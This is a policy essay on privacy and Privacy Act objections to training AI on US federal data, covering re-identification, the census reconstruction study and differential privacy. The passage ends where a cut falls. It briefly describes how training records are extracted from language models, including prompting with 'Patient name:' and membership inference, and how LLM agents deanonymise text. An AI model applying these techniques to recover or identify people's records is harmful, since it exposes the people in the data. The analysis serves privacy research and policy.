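# Privacy and civil liberties objections to using federal data for AI training

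## What is being proposed, and whose information do federal datasets hold?

The United States government holds one of the largest collections of data in the world. Its agencies track the weather, fund genome research, survey households, collect taxes and pay benefits, and they keep the resulting data. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has been trying to open more of this data to people who train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using a body of data, and traces of that data may remain in the model.

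The administration has talked mostly about science. But federal data also describe people, who gave the information to get food assistance or because the law required them to file a tax return. Three American advocacy groups have raised objections that bear on the policy: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The technical concern is that someone could identify people from the data or from the model. The legal concern is that the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law on federal records about individuals, forbids such use or should. The objections also draw on recent experience, because staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gained access to records at many agencies in 2025. The strength of these objections depends first on what the government has proposed, and the proposals are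 less specific than the arguments about them.

### The three policy documents

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. One section, "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets", sets the aim of creating the largest and best "AI-ready" scientific datasets in the world, and requires the country to do so while ensuring "civil liberties, privacy, and confidentiality protections" (archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In practice, "AI-ready" data are data that someone has cleaned, labelled and formatted so that a model can use them.

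Some of the measures that follow give the condition substance. The White House wants the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy to set up secure computing environments for restricted federal data, closed systems where approved users can work with sensitive data without taking a copy away. It also wants a public portal for the National Secure Data Service, an NSF demonstration project for controlled access, and overdue regulations under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose only the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive" datasets that AI models use in their work. The plan leaves an important question open, because the "AI use-cases" it describes for the secure environments could mean training a model on restricted data or only running a finished model on it.

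Four months later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), required the Department of Energy to build a single computing platform and to use "Federal scientific datasets" to train scientific foundation models, which are large general-purpose models for fields such as chemistry or biology. It also gave the department 120 days to plan how to bring in datasets from federally funded research, universities, approved companies and "other agencies".

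The order mentions privacy twice. Access to datasets on the platform must be consistent with applicable "classification, privacy, and intellectual property protections", and outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" data-access rules that include compliance with privacy requirements. Both clauses refer to existing law and add no new privacy standard. The order also cannot loosen the law, so an agency that could not lawfully hand over a personal record before Trump signed it still cannot do so. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in their legal commentary, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, that an executive order cannot itself supply new funding or legal authority.

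A year into the Genesis Mission, around 15 federal agencies have joined and committed more than $5 billion, and a consortium of outside organisations has grown to about 70, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Wilkinson (2026) had reported in October, in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies contributing resources. Darío Gil, the Energy official who directs the Mission, told Wilkinson that making existing datasets AI-ready still required "a huge amount of effort". Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft would cap Genesis-related work at roughly $468 million. The unfinished state of the work probably helps the objectors,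 since it is easier to argue about the rules for a data pipeline before it is built. The Genesis Mission's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers what the programme's website collects from visitors, such as email addresses for a newsletter, and does not address those rules.

The most recent proposal, the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), also has the most sweeping wording. The administration sent this list of legislative recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. Its section on innovation recommends that Congress pay to "make federal datasets accessible to industry and academia in AI-ready formats" for training. The recommendation has no privacy condition and no longer includes the word "scientific". The framework's privacy provisions concern children. They cover parental controls, age checks, and a request that Congress confirm that existing child-privacy protections apply to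 AI, including limits on collecting data for model training. The drafters therefore addressed the link between privacy and training for children who use AI products, but not for the people in federal files.

The framework changes no law by itself. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled plans to turn it into legislation within a week of its release (Saubestre, 2026, *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*).

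### What counts as a federal dataset

"Federal datasets" is a phrase that covers very different things, and for a privacy argument three classes matter.

Some data do not describe individual people. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes economic series such as the unemployment rate, which is based on people's survey answers but contains no information about any one of them. Machines increasingly read such data. Hart (2026) writes that computers make up half of FRED's "friends" in *The Fed's 35-year open data bet is a model*, a commentary that holds up FRED as an example for every agency that publishes data.

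Federal datasets also include research data about people, which agencies release only under restrictions. At the Census Bureau's research data centers, the standard example, approved researchers analyse confidential records inside a secure enclave. The Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* lists the centers among systems that "keep data in situ and move analysis to the data".

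Administrative records are the records agencies accumulate while running programmes. For example, a file of claims for SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, holds names, addresses and incomes because the programme cannot pay people without them. Claimants did not fill in the form with research in mind.

Data can move between these classes. For example, an agency can remove the names from an administrative file and offer it to researchers. Whether someone could still work out whom a record describes, which is called re-identification, is a separate question. The classes are still good enough to sort the three documents.

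| | Data about no one | Restricted research data about people | Administrative records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Named: physical, chemical and materials data | Named: controlled access in secure environments | Not named, though the 2018 statistics law may bring some in |
| Executive Order 14363 (November 2025) | Covered by "Federal scientific datasets" | Unclear: biotechnology is a priority field, but the order names no data about people | Unclear: "other agencies" may contribute data "as appropriate" |
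| Legislative framework (March 2026) | Unclear: "federal datasets" only | Unclear | Unclear |

The 2018 law contains a "presumption of accessibility", under which agencies should by default share their data, including administrative records, with statistical agencies that request them to build evidence. The law restricts what statistical agencies may then do with the data, and the Action Plan pairs the measure with protecting confidential data from inappropriate access, so this is very different from giving tax files to an AI company. But it is the only part of the plan that plausibly involves administrative records.

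Most of the executive order's priority fields are ones like nuclear fusion, semiconductors and critical materials, for which food-assistance claims are useless. Biotechnology is the exception, because some of the most valuable biological data, such as genomes, come from individuals. The framework's scope is less clear. Its wording may be shorthand for the scientific datasets in the two earlier documents, which is the natural guess, but read literally it covers everything the government holds.

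### Three things an agency can do with a file

Suppose the Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, has a file of benefit claims with one row per household, listing name, Social Security number, address, income, and amount paid.

A team at the department could train a model on the file to identify which combinations of income and household size tend to go with overpayment. Even if the team then deleted the file, the model might still hold traces of particular rows. Anyone who received a copy of the model would receive those traces too.

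An official could instead give the file to a model that a company finished training last year, and ask it to find duplicate claims. This is called inputting data, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The main concerns are who can see the file during processing and whether the company keeps it. If the company stores the file and trains its next model on it, the file becomes training data too.

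The department could instead use Social Security numbers to match the file against tax returns and immigration records. This is data consolidation, which requires only an ordinary database query, not AI. It produces a fuller picture of each household than any single agency had before. EPIC recalls in its 2025 comments on reforming the Privacy Act that the law's drafters already worried that one institution might some day assemble a detailed dossier on any person.

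An agency can do all three in a row, but it helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one tends not to cover the others. If Congress required consent before training, an official could still upload the claims file to a chatbot, and two agencies could still merge their databases. If Congress banned the merging, a department could still train models on its own records. In much of the public debate, people conflate these acts, usually by citing a case of consolidation as evidence about training.

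### What EPIC, CDT and EFF have said

EPIC is a research and advocacy centre in Washington, founded in 1994, that works on privacy through litigation and policy. Of the three groups, it has gone furthest on AI training. In comments addressed to Representative Lori Trahan, it proposes that Congress amend the Privacy Act to require an agency to get a person's "affirmative express consent" before using that person's information to train an AI system. The agency would generally ask when it first collected the information. EPIC wants this change because, it argues, users of a finished system can often access its training data and, in many cases, identify the people described. In the same comments, EPIC rightly treats feeding Education Department records into an AI system as a separate problem of disclosure.

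CDT is a nonpartisan non-profit that works on digital civil rights and civil liberties. In March 2025, when the government invited suggestions for the Action Plan, CDT (2025) warned that AI in government could lead to "potential leakage of sensitive information" and open new routes for attackers. The warning was about agencies using AI in their own work, and CDT proposed holding those uses to existing privacy and security requirements, such as privacy impact assessments. It did not object to training on federal data as such. It also urged the administration to prioritise the National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power, tools and data. This suggests that CDT does not oppose the use of public data for AI in principle.

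EFF, founded in 1990, defends civil liberties online through lawsuits, policy analysis and software. *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), its response to the same invitation, addresses automated decisions by government and copyright. EFF thinks AI training probably does not infringe copyright in most cases, but that view concerns published works and does not extend to benefit files. EFF's disputes with the government over personal records have mainly concerned access and consolidation. In July 2025, for example, it joined EPIC and the group Protect Democracy in a court brief about the bulk disclosure of Medicaid data to the Department of Homeland Security for immigration enforcement.

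CDT and EFF wrote their comments four months before the Action Plan existed, so they could not have been responding to its data provisions. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) came out the same day as the plan, but it discusses state regulation and consumer protection, not the datasets. None of the three groups appears to have publicly objected to the Genesis Mission on data grounds.

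Only EPIC seems to have addressed the datasets item in the 2026 framework, and only briefly. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) lists "a mandate to make federal datasets available for AI training" among the signs of nearly unfettered AI development, and correctly complains that the framework has no general privacy protections. "Mandate" is too strong, because the White House only asked Congress for resources. CDT's and EFF's views on the item are unknown, and their silence should not be counted as support or opposition.

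### The case for opening the data

The first argument for the policy is that taxpayers funded the instruments, surveys and research grants but get little from data in a format that no model can read. Good scientific models also depend on good data, which often no company could have gathered alone. The models that predict protein structures, which the White House cites in the Action Plan as something AI can already do, were trained on a public archive that laboratories had been adding to since the 1970s. If federal repositories hold similar archives on materials or climate that are only half-documented, delay in making them usable holds back similar scientific work.

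Support for this agenda extends beyond one president. Omaar (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Marks a Coherent National Push for Faster American Science*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, notes that Congress had already endorsed it through a bipartisan science project. Parts of the Genesis Mission also resemble an initiative that the Energy Department launched under President Biden in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*.

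There is also a fairness argument, since the largest AI companies can buy data or collect their own, while university laboratories often cannot. CDT makes much the same point in favour of the National AI Research Resource, which would give access to researchers and start-ups that lack the means for frontier work.

Supporters also have a serious case for using data about people, though it is harder to make. Refusing access also does harm, mostly to people who can't be identified. The Federation of American Scientists says that privacy risks, unclear law and institutional caution hold up research on data from digital learning platforms, so officials decide how to help pupils catch up without timely evidence. The Data Foundation, a group that promotes the use of government data, welcomed the Action Plan's secure environments as a chance for "responsible, privacy-preserving scientific data sharing".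 On this view, the alternative to controlled access is to leave useful data unused, as happens now.

The case for training AI on federal data is very hard to rebut when the data describe no one, because there is no privacy to lose. It is weakest for administrative records. Models trained on them might help agencies catch fraud or cut paperwork, benefits that CDT itself acknowledges for AI in government, but claimants gave their details to get food assistance. For restricted research data, the case depends on secure enclaves, which keep the records inside and release only results. This works well when the result is a table of averages, which a reviewer can check before release. But a trained model is also a result, and it may consist of billions of numbers that no reviewer can interpret. The enclave protects people only if the released model does not contain their records.

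## Can people be identified from data used to train a model?

EPIC's technical objection is that users of an AI system can often reach its training data and can then, in many cases, work out whom the data describe. EPIC cites no study for either claim, and the two need different evidence. Getting records back out of a model is called extraction. Identifying the person in an unnamed record usually means matching it with other data, which can be done with any dataset an agency releases, even if no one trains a model on it. Researchers have studied matching for longer than extraction, and its risks are easier to measure.

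### Matching released data with other data

Suppose an agency releases health records without names but leaves in each person's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Take a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, all under 80. There are 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible birth dates and two sexes, which makes 58,400 combinations. If the residents spread evenly across them, the chance that none of the other 9,999 shares a particular resident's combination is

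(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 84%.

About 8,400 residents would therefore be unique in the file. Anyone with a list that includes names and the same three facts, such as a voter roll, could use it to put names to those residents' health records.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on Executive Branch Agency Handling of CAI containing PII* puts the figure for the whole country lower, at 63%. ZIP code size explains part of the gap, since the same formula gives only about 60% for a ZIP code of 30,000 people, and many Americans live in ZIP codes at least that large. People of similar ages also tend to live near each other. In a college town, thousands of residents share a handful of birth years, so more of them share an exact birth date. Extra fields raise the figure, and the Federation quotes 99.98% for datasets with 15 characteristics per person.

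These percentages are closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because the attacker also needs a second list that is accurate and covers the right people. The agency can also easily reduce the risk by replacing the date of birth with age in years, which leaves only 160 combinations in the ZIP code, with about 62 people in each.

That defence fails when other columns are distinctive in themselves. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, a 2018 study, used physical activity data from a federal health survey. It trained an algorithm on some days of each adult's activity, along with demographic details, and tested whether the algorithm could identify the same adult from other days. The algorithm succeeded for about 95% of adults, but for only 32% when age and sex were the only demographic details. Both sets of days came from the same survey.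 A real attacker would first need named activity records for the same people, which a fitness company might have but most others would not.

Because of risks like these, CDT (2024) told the White House budget office that agencies should check training data for fields such as ZIP codes and demographic details, even when the data do not appear to identify anyone. Combined agency databases make this check more urgent, because whoever holds them already has a second list to match against the training data.

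### The census reconstruction and its critics

Statistical agencies have long treated tables as safer than individual records because a count does not describe any one person. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, most of them for census blocks, the smallest areas it reports on, which can contain a single person. Its main privacy protection was swapping some households between locations before making the tables.

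In the smallest blocks, the attack can be done by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that the resident was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Combining the tables gives a record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, the researchers turned each count in only 34 of the 180 sets of tables into an equation about the unknown records, then used software to find records that satisfied all the equations. When ages are grouped into bands, only one set of records fits the tables in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. For those blocks, an attacker could be certain that the reconstructed records exactly matched the Bureau's internal (swapped) file.

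Reconstructed records have no names, so Abowd and colleagues matched them by block, sex and age with files that did. They then checked whether the race and ethnicity they had assigned to each name agreed with that person's real census answers. Using commercial databases from around 2010, they made 166 million matches, of which 41% were right. To simulate a very well-informed attacker, they used names and ages from the census itself and made 268 million matches, of which 78% were right.

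Chance explains much of those rates. Ruggles and Van Riper made this objection in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), which examined an earlier version of the work in which 46.48% of reconstructed records matched a real person on the same block. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result.

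Abowd and colleagues accept the point about averages. In their own commercial-data test, guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 45.9% of the time, more often than the reconstruction. But that guess is nearly always wrong for people who differ from their neighbours. So they looked at 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. The well-informed attacker could attempt a match for 2.4 million of them and was right 95% of the time. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right about 20% of the time. This is a convincing reply to the objection about chance, although it covers only about 1% of the population.

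Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, so no single one proves anything. The later study largely answers this objection too. It shows that 70% of blocks have only one solution, and calculates that at most 20.1% of all records nationally could differ between any two solutions.

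The critics have a stronger case about actual harm. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census collects little sensitive information. Abowd and colleagues respond that race was only their test case, and that the same method could show whether a child is adopted or a household exceeds the occupancy limit in its lease. The argument that the data are harmless is much weaker for benefit or health files, whose contents a stranger might well want to know.

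### Language models as matching tools

Until recently, matching at scale needed two tables with similar columns. Large language models (LLMs) can now do it with ordinary prose. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a system that picks identifying details out of a person's writing, searches for candidates with similar details, and reasons about the best ones to rule out false matches. With internet access, their agent identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in interviews published by the AI company Anthropic. It did this with high precision, achieving what would take a human investigator hours. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) is about the same interviews, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) is about agents that search the web to re-identify anonymised text.

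Federal agencies hold a lot of written text, including doctors' notes, appeal letters and caseworkers' comments. A letter that mentions a rare illness, a factory closure and a daughter at the state college can identify a family even after an agency deletes every name. The risk is smaller for people with little information about them online, and smaller still for a row of payment amounts, which may match nothing on the web. But agencies can no longer assume that identifying someone from written text takes too much work to be worthwhile.

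The attacks use the LLM for matching and do not require it to have been trained on the victims' records. A rule about training, such as the consent requirement that EPIC proposes, would not stop these attacks.

### Getting records out of a trained model

A model mostly retains patterns that many training records share. But it can also retain a record that fits no pattern, or that appears many times, in enough detail for someone to recover it, which is called memorisation. To extract such a record from a language model, an attacker might type the start of a likely entry, such as "Patient name:", and see how the model continues, repeating this thousands of times.

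Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Models tend to predict records they were trained on slightly better than other records, so the attacker compares how well the model predicts this record with how well it predicts similar ones that were not in the training data. A successful attack reveals only whether the record was used, but that can be serious. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, for example, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they have HIV.

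The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has restricted models trained on human genomes because of these risks. It holds the genomes in controlled-access repositories, which only approved researchers may use. In *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a notice of 28 March 2025, NIH classed generative models trained on these genomes, including their weights, as "Data Derivatives", so the same limits on sharing apply to the models as to the data. Researchers may still train such models with NIH's approval, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep them once the project closes. The notice also bars researchers from entering controlled-access data into public AI tools through prompts.

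Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) explained that generative models "may memorize and leak underlying data", and called the restrictions a temporary pause. It also asked the public how large the risk was, which suggests that NIH imposed the restrictions as a precaution. In one of the studies it cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered thousands of verbatim passages of training text from ChatGPT. This proves that extraction can work on a commercial product, but much of a chatbot's training text comes from the web, where the same passage may appear on many pages. A genome or a hospital record may appear only once, so the result does not directly show that such data could be extracted.

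The pause still appears to be in force. NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data in December of that year, and Harvard Medical School's November 2026 list of regulatory changes shows it as still under consideration. The pause matters for the Genesis Mission because biotechnology is one of its priority fields, and under the current rules a foundation model trained on NIH's controlled-access genomes could not be released to the public.

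The risk depends heavily on the model. It is highest when a large model was trained on rare or repeated records and its developer has released the weights. Anyone with the weights can make unlimited attempts to extract records and can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to any given record, and the developer cannot filter the answers or recall the model. For example, an LLM trained on ten years of caseworkers' notes, in which the same families appear every month, would be a poor candidate for release. The risk is lowest for a small model, such as one that estimates the chance of overpayment from income and household size. It may have only a few dozen weights, trained on data from millions of households, so it can store almost nothing about any one of them, and an official who sees only a score can extract very little.

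EPIC is right that training data can be extracted from a model, and NIH's rules show that at least one federal agency agrees. EPIC's word "often" is harder to defend for government models in general. Its second step, identifying people from the extracted data, is better supported, since the ZIP-code arithmetic and the census study both show how little information is needed to single someone out. Some extracted text already contains the person's name, so this step isn't always needed.

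### Technical protections and their costs

The strongest protection on paper is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a result. Call the training procedure M, and take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of a differential privacy guarantee, and a smaller ε is stronger. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman's record is in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 1. At ε = 1, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72, so the observer's estimate can rise to at most 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. If the agency trains a second model on the same data with the same guarantee, the epsilons add up to 2 and the limit rises to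 88%. At ε = 5 the limit is above 99%, which gives her very little protection, so a promise of differential privacy means little unless the agency states its ε.

To get the guarantee, developers cap each person's influence on the weights and add random noise. The methods they use in practice usually allow a tiny chance of exceeding the limit. The noise makes the model less accurate and tends to obscure rare patterns first, which is a loss for anyone studying a rare disease. The guarantee also doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020. Anyone can guess a resident's race from that figure, whether or not she filled in the form.

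The best evidence that differential privacy works comes from the census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 census's differentially private system to the 2010 data, the attacker's accuracy for the most exposed group fell from 95% to 22%, about as good as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households reduced accuracy only to 78%. In 2025 EPIC cited the 2020 system as a success and urged Congress to require such techniques more widely. Its proposal to require consent before training makes no exception for models that use these techniques.

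The government has since moved the other way. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two bureaus must prefer coarsening, which makes details less precise, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), the order gave no reason, but Census officials have said that noise is hard to explain and erodes trust in the statistics. Their concern has some merit, since the noise affects population counts for every area below the state level, and people use those counts to draw districts and study neighbourhoods.

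But the ban does not remove the conflict between accuracy and privacy, and the legal duty of confidentiality still applies. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, expects future releases to be either much less useful or unsafe. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census. At a public session in August, Census leaders said they were not discontinuing any data products, according to Hart (2026) in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that they conceded the ban will make some data impossible to publish. Both can be true if a product continues with less local detail. The order does not cover AI training,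 so an agency could still train a model with differential privacy, although the administration has rejected the technique in its best-known federal use.

Secure computing environments avoid adding noise, and NIH's rules effectively keep the model inside along with the records. This is probably the safest arrangement for genomes, but most scientists can never use the model, and researchers must delete it when their project ends unless NIH renews the project. AMIA (2026), an association for medical informatics, has asked NIH to support "reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments" and to avoid security standards that poorer institutions cannot afford. An agency could also let outsiders query a model that stays inside. Attackers would have much less to work with than if they had the weights, but they could still try to extract training data through their queries.

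Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, so an agency can give them to developers and keep the originals. But the program that generates them learns from real records and may reproduce some of them. Adding differential privacy to the generator addresses this but makes the data less accurate, as happened with the census. The 2020 census system produces, in effect, a synthetic file with one row per person. When Abowd and colleagues ran it on the 2010 data, 37% of the rows matched a real person's block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, compared with 96% under the old swapping method. Under the 2020 system, the match rate was 77% in blocks of 1,000 people or more and 8% in blocks with fewer than ten. A model trained on such a file could therefore learn a fair amount about heavily populated blocks but almost nothing reliable about the smallest ones.

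## Does the Privacy Act allow agencies to train AI on personal records?

The Privacy Act of 1974 (5 U.S.C. 552a) does not mention AI. It mainly controls who may see a federal record about a person and puts far fewer limits on how an agency uses the record internally. An agency therefore faces few obstacles if its own staff train the model, but significant ones if it wants to give named records to a company for training.

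### What the Act covers

The Act binds federal agencies and protects US citizens and lawful permanent residents. It does not protect other non-citizens, such as foreign students and asylum seekers, although agencies hold records on millions of them. A "record" is information about a person that includes a name, number or other identifying detail. Most of the Act's rules apply only if the record is in a "system of records", a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name or another identifier.

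Courts have read that definition narrowly. An agency must actually look people up by name, not just be able to, according to *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a February 2026 blueprint for reforming the Act from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In 1977, a commission that Congress had set up to review the Act pointed out that this leaves searches by other traits uncovered. The Veterans Administration, for example, had produced lists of names for another agency by searching on psychiatric diagnosis, age and other traits. A benefits agency, though, looks up claimants by name or Social Security number every day, so its claims file is almost certainly a system of records.

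The Privacy Act bars an agency from disclosing a record in a system of records to anyone, including another agency, unless the person the record is about requests the disclosure or consents to it in writing. This rule has thirteen exceptions, three of which matter for AI training. The need-to-know exception lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their duties. The routine-use exception allows disclosure for a purpose "compatible with" the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The third exception lets an agency give records to someone who promises in writing to use them solely for statistical research or reporting, as long as the records are "not individually identifiable" when they leave the agency.

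Agencies must publish a Federal Register notice describing each system and its routine uses. They must give the public 30 days to comment on a new use, but they do not have to follow the comments.

### Giving ten million benefit records to a company

Suppose a company wants to train a model and asks a benefits agency for ten million claim records, including names, Social Security numbers, incomes and payment histories.

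Written consent would satisfy the Act, but it is hard to get. If a fifth of claimants agreed, the company would have two million records. People who have moved house or who distrust the government would probably be missing, so the model would be less reliable for people like them.

The agency could instead publish a routine use that covers AI training. That use must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data, but the Act does not define "compatible". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has accepted disclosures that "would not actually frustrate the purposes for which the information was gathered". The Third Circuit, another appeals court, requires a concrete relationship between the two purposes. Training a general-purpose chatbot has no such relationship to paying benefits, so the agency should lose under the Third Circuit's test, but it might win under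 the looser one. The agency would have a stronger case if it hired the company to build a model that detects overpayments in the programme. Agencies commonly list disclosure to contractors as a routine use, and catching overpayments is close to the reason the agency collected the data.

In practice, agencies write routine uses very broadly. Trahan's office found that the Transportation Department lists sharing records with foreign governments for counter-terrorism as a routine use of a system in which consumers report unsafe motor carriers. Presidents can also order routine uses across the government. In March 2025, Trump told agencies to add one that lets the Treasury receive records to prevent improper payments, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, later supplied the wording. A president could do the same for AI training, and the new use would stand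 until someone persuaded a court to reject it.

The research exception does not cover the file as it stands, because names and Social Security numbers identify people. Removing them may not be enough if the remaining fields still single people out. The company must also promise to use the records solely for statistical research or reporting. A university study of which households lose benefits by mistake is clearly statistical research. A company training a commercial product could argue that training is statistical too, because it consists of estimating numbers from data. But the Act defines a statistical record as one not used in decisions about identifiable people, and using the records to train a model that later scores individual claimants is hard to reconcile with that definition. No court appears to have decided this question.

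Legally, the easiest route is to remove identifying details from the file and release it as de-identified data. The file then arguably contains no "records", and the agency needs neither consent nor an exception. The Act's definition refers to details "assigned to the individual", such as a name or number, and Trahan's office argues that it does not directly cover data that identify someone only in combination. On that reading, an agency could publish every claimant's ZIP code, birth date and sex, despite the risk of re-identification. OMB's policy uses a broader definition that includes information that could be linked to a person. But that policy is guidance to agencies, and whether a claimant can sue under the Act depends on the Act's definition.

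Stricter laws protect some federal files. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns confidential unless a specific provision allows disclosure, so publishing a routine use would not be enough to release them. Title 13 limits the Census Bureau to statistical uses of people's census answers and forbids publications that identify respondents. HIPAA, the 1996 health-privacy law, covers most health providers and health insurers, including Medicare. One of its two de-identification methods requires removing 18 kinds of detail, including full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes. HIPAA does not cover most benefit files, even if they mention a claimant's illness.

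### Training by the agency's own staff

If the agency's own data scientists train the overpayment model on government computers, the need-to-know exception probably covers them, because finding overpayments is part of the agency's work and they need the records to do it. Agencies do not have to log disclosures under this exception, so a claimant who asked who had seen her record might never learn about the training. Large departments benefit most, since their components count as one agency. EPIC accepts, for example, that the US Marshals Service may give records to an FBI recipient who needs them, because both belong to the Justice Department.

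The Privacy Act still allows an agency to keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or executive order requires. Staff building a general department-wide chatbot would struggle to explain why they needed ten million payment histories. The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops a system that handles identifiable data. According to a 2022 survey that EPIC and Trahan's office cite, only a quarter of agencies always started these assessments early enough to influence the design.

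Frazier (2025), in *Using AI to Improve the Government*, argues that entering personal records into a company's AI system is probably a disclosure to that company. He thinks the answer is less clear if the model runs on the government's own computers. The same reasoning suggests that in-house training discloses records only to the staff who do it.

Whether the agency can share the finished model is a harder question. If the weights are a record, sharing them is a disclosure, and the agency again needs consent or an exception.

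It is reasonable to argue that a model's weights are a record. The Act covers "any item, collection, or grouping of information about an individual", whatever its format. If a model has memorised a claimant's name, address and income and can reproduce them, the agency holds that information in the weights just as it does in the claims file. The main argument against is the retrieval test, because staff who use the model only to score new claims never look anyone up by name. In another office, staff might type a claimant's name into a chatbot to get her details, so the same weights could belong to a system of records in one office and not in the other. A court might also hesitate to treat the weights as a record because people have a right to see and correct their records, and nobody can reliably correct one person's data inside a model.

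No court appears to have ruled on this question. NIH has already adopted a policy of treating model weights like the data used to train them, and other agencies could do the same without waiting for a ruling.

### What people can do about a violation

A claimant whose record the agency unlawfully disclosed can sue for damages if the disclosure had an adverse effect on her and the agency acted intentionally or willfully. The minimum award is $1,000, which would total $10 billion for ten million claimants, but almost none of them would collect it, because having a record in a training set rarely causes a financial loss they could prove. The Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that a plaintiff must prove some actual damages to receive the minimum, and in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that only financial loss counts.

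Bringing these cases to court is difficult. Since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), plaintiffs have had to show a concrete harm that resembles one American courts have traditionally recognised. Judges disagree about whether unauthorised access to a government file counts as such a harm.

Most claimants would presumably rather stop the training than sue for damages afterwards. But under the Privacy Act, courts can order an agency only to show people their own records or to correct them. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) explains that plaintiffs who want to block disclosures therefore turn to the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency actions. They must show that the agency's action is final and that they have no other adequate remedy. Agencies reply that damages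 under the Privacy Act are an adequate remedy, but few people can get them. One appeals court has suggested, in a case about DOGE, that the Privacy Act may rule out using the Administrative Procedure Act to block disclosures.

Even a successful suit might leave the model in use. The Center for American Progress' *A 21st Century Privacy Act* points out that the Privacy Act does not expressly require anyone to delete unlawfully used data or a model built on them. A judge who set aside the agency's decision might order the agency to delete its copy, but the company holding another copy may not be a party to the case. An official who knowingly and willfully makes an unlawful disclosure commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000.

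### Rules for contractors

Contracts can prohibit AI training even where the Act does not. In memo M-25-22, issued on 3 April 2025, OMB tells agencies to permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents, a decision in which the people described in the data have no say.

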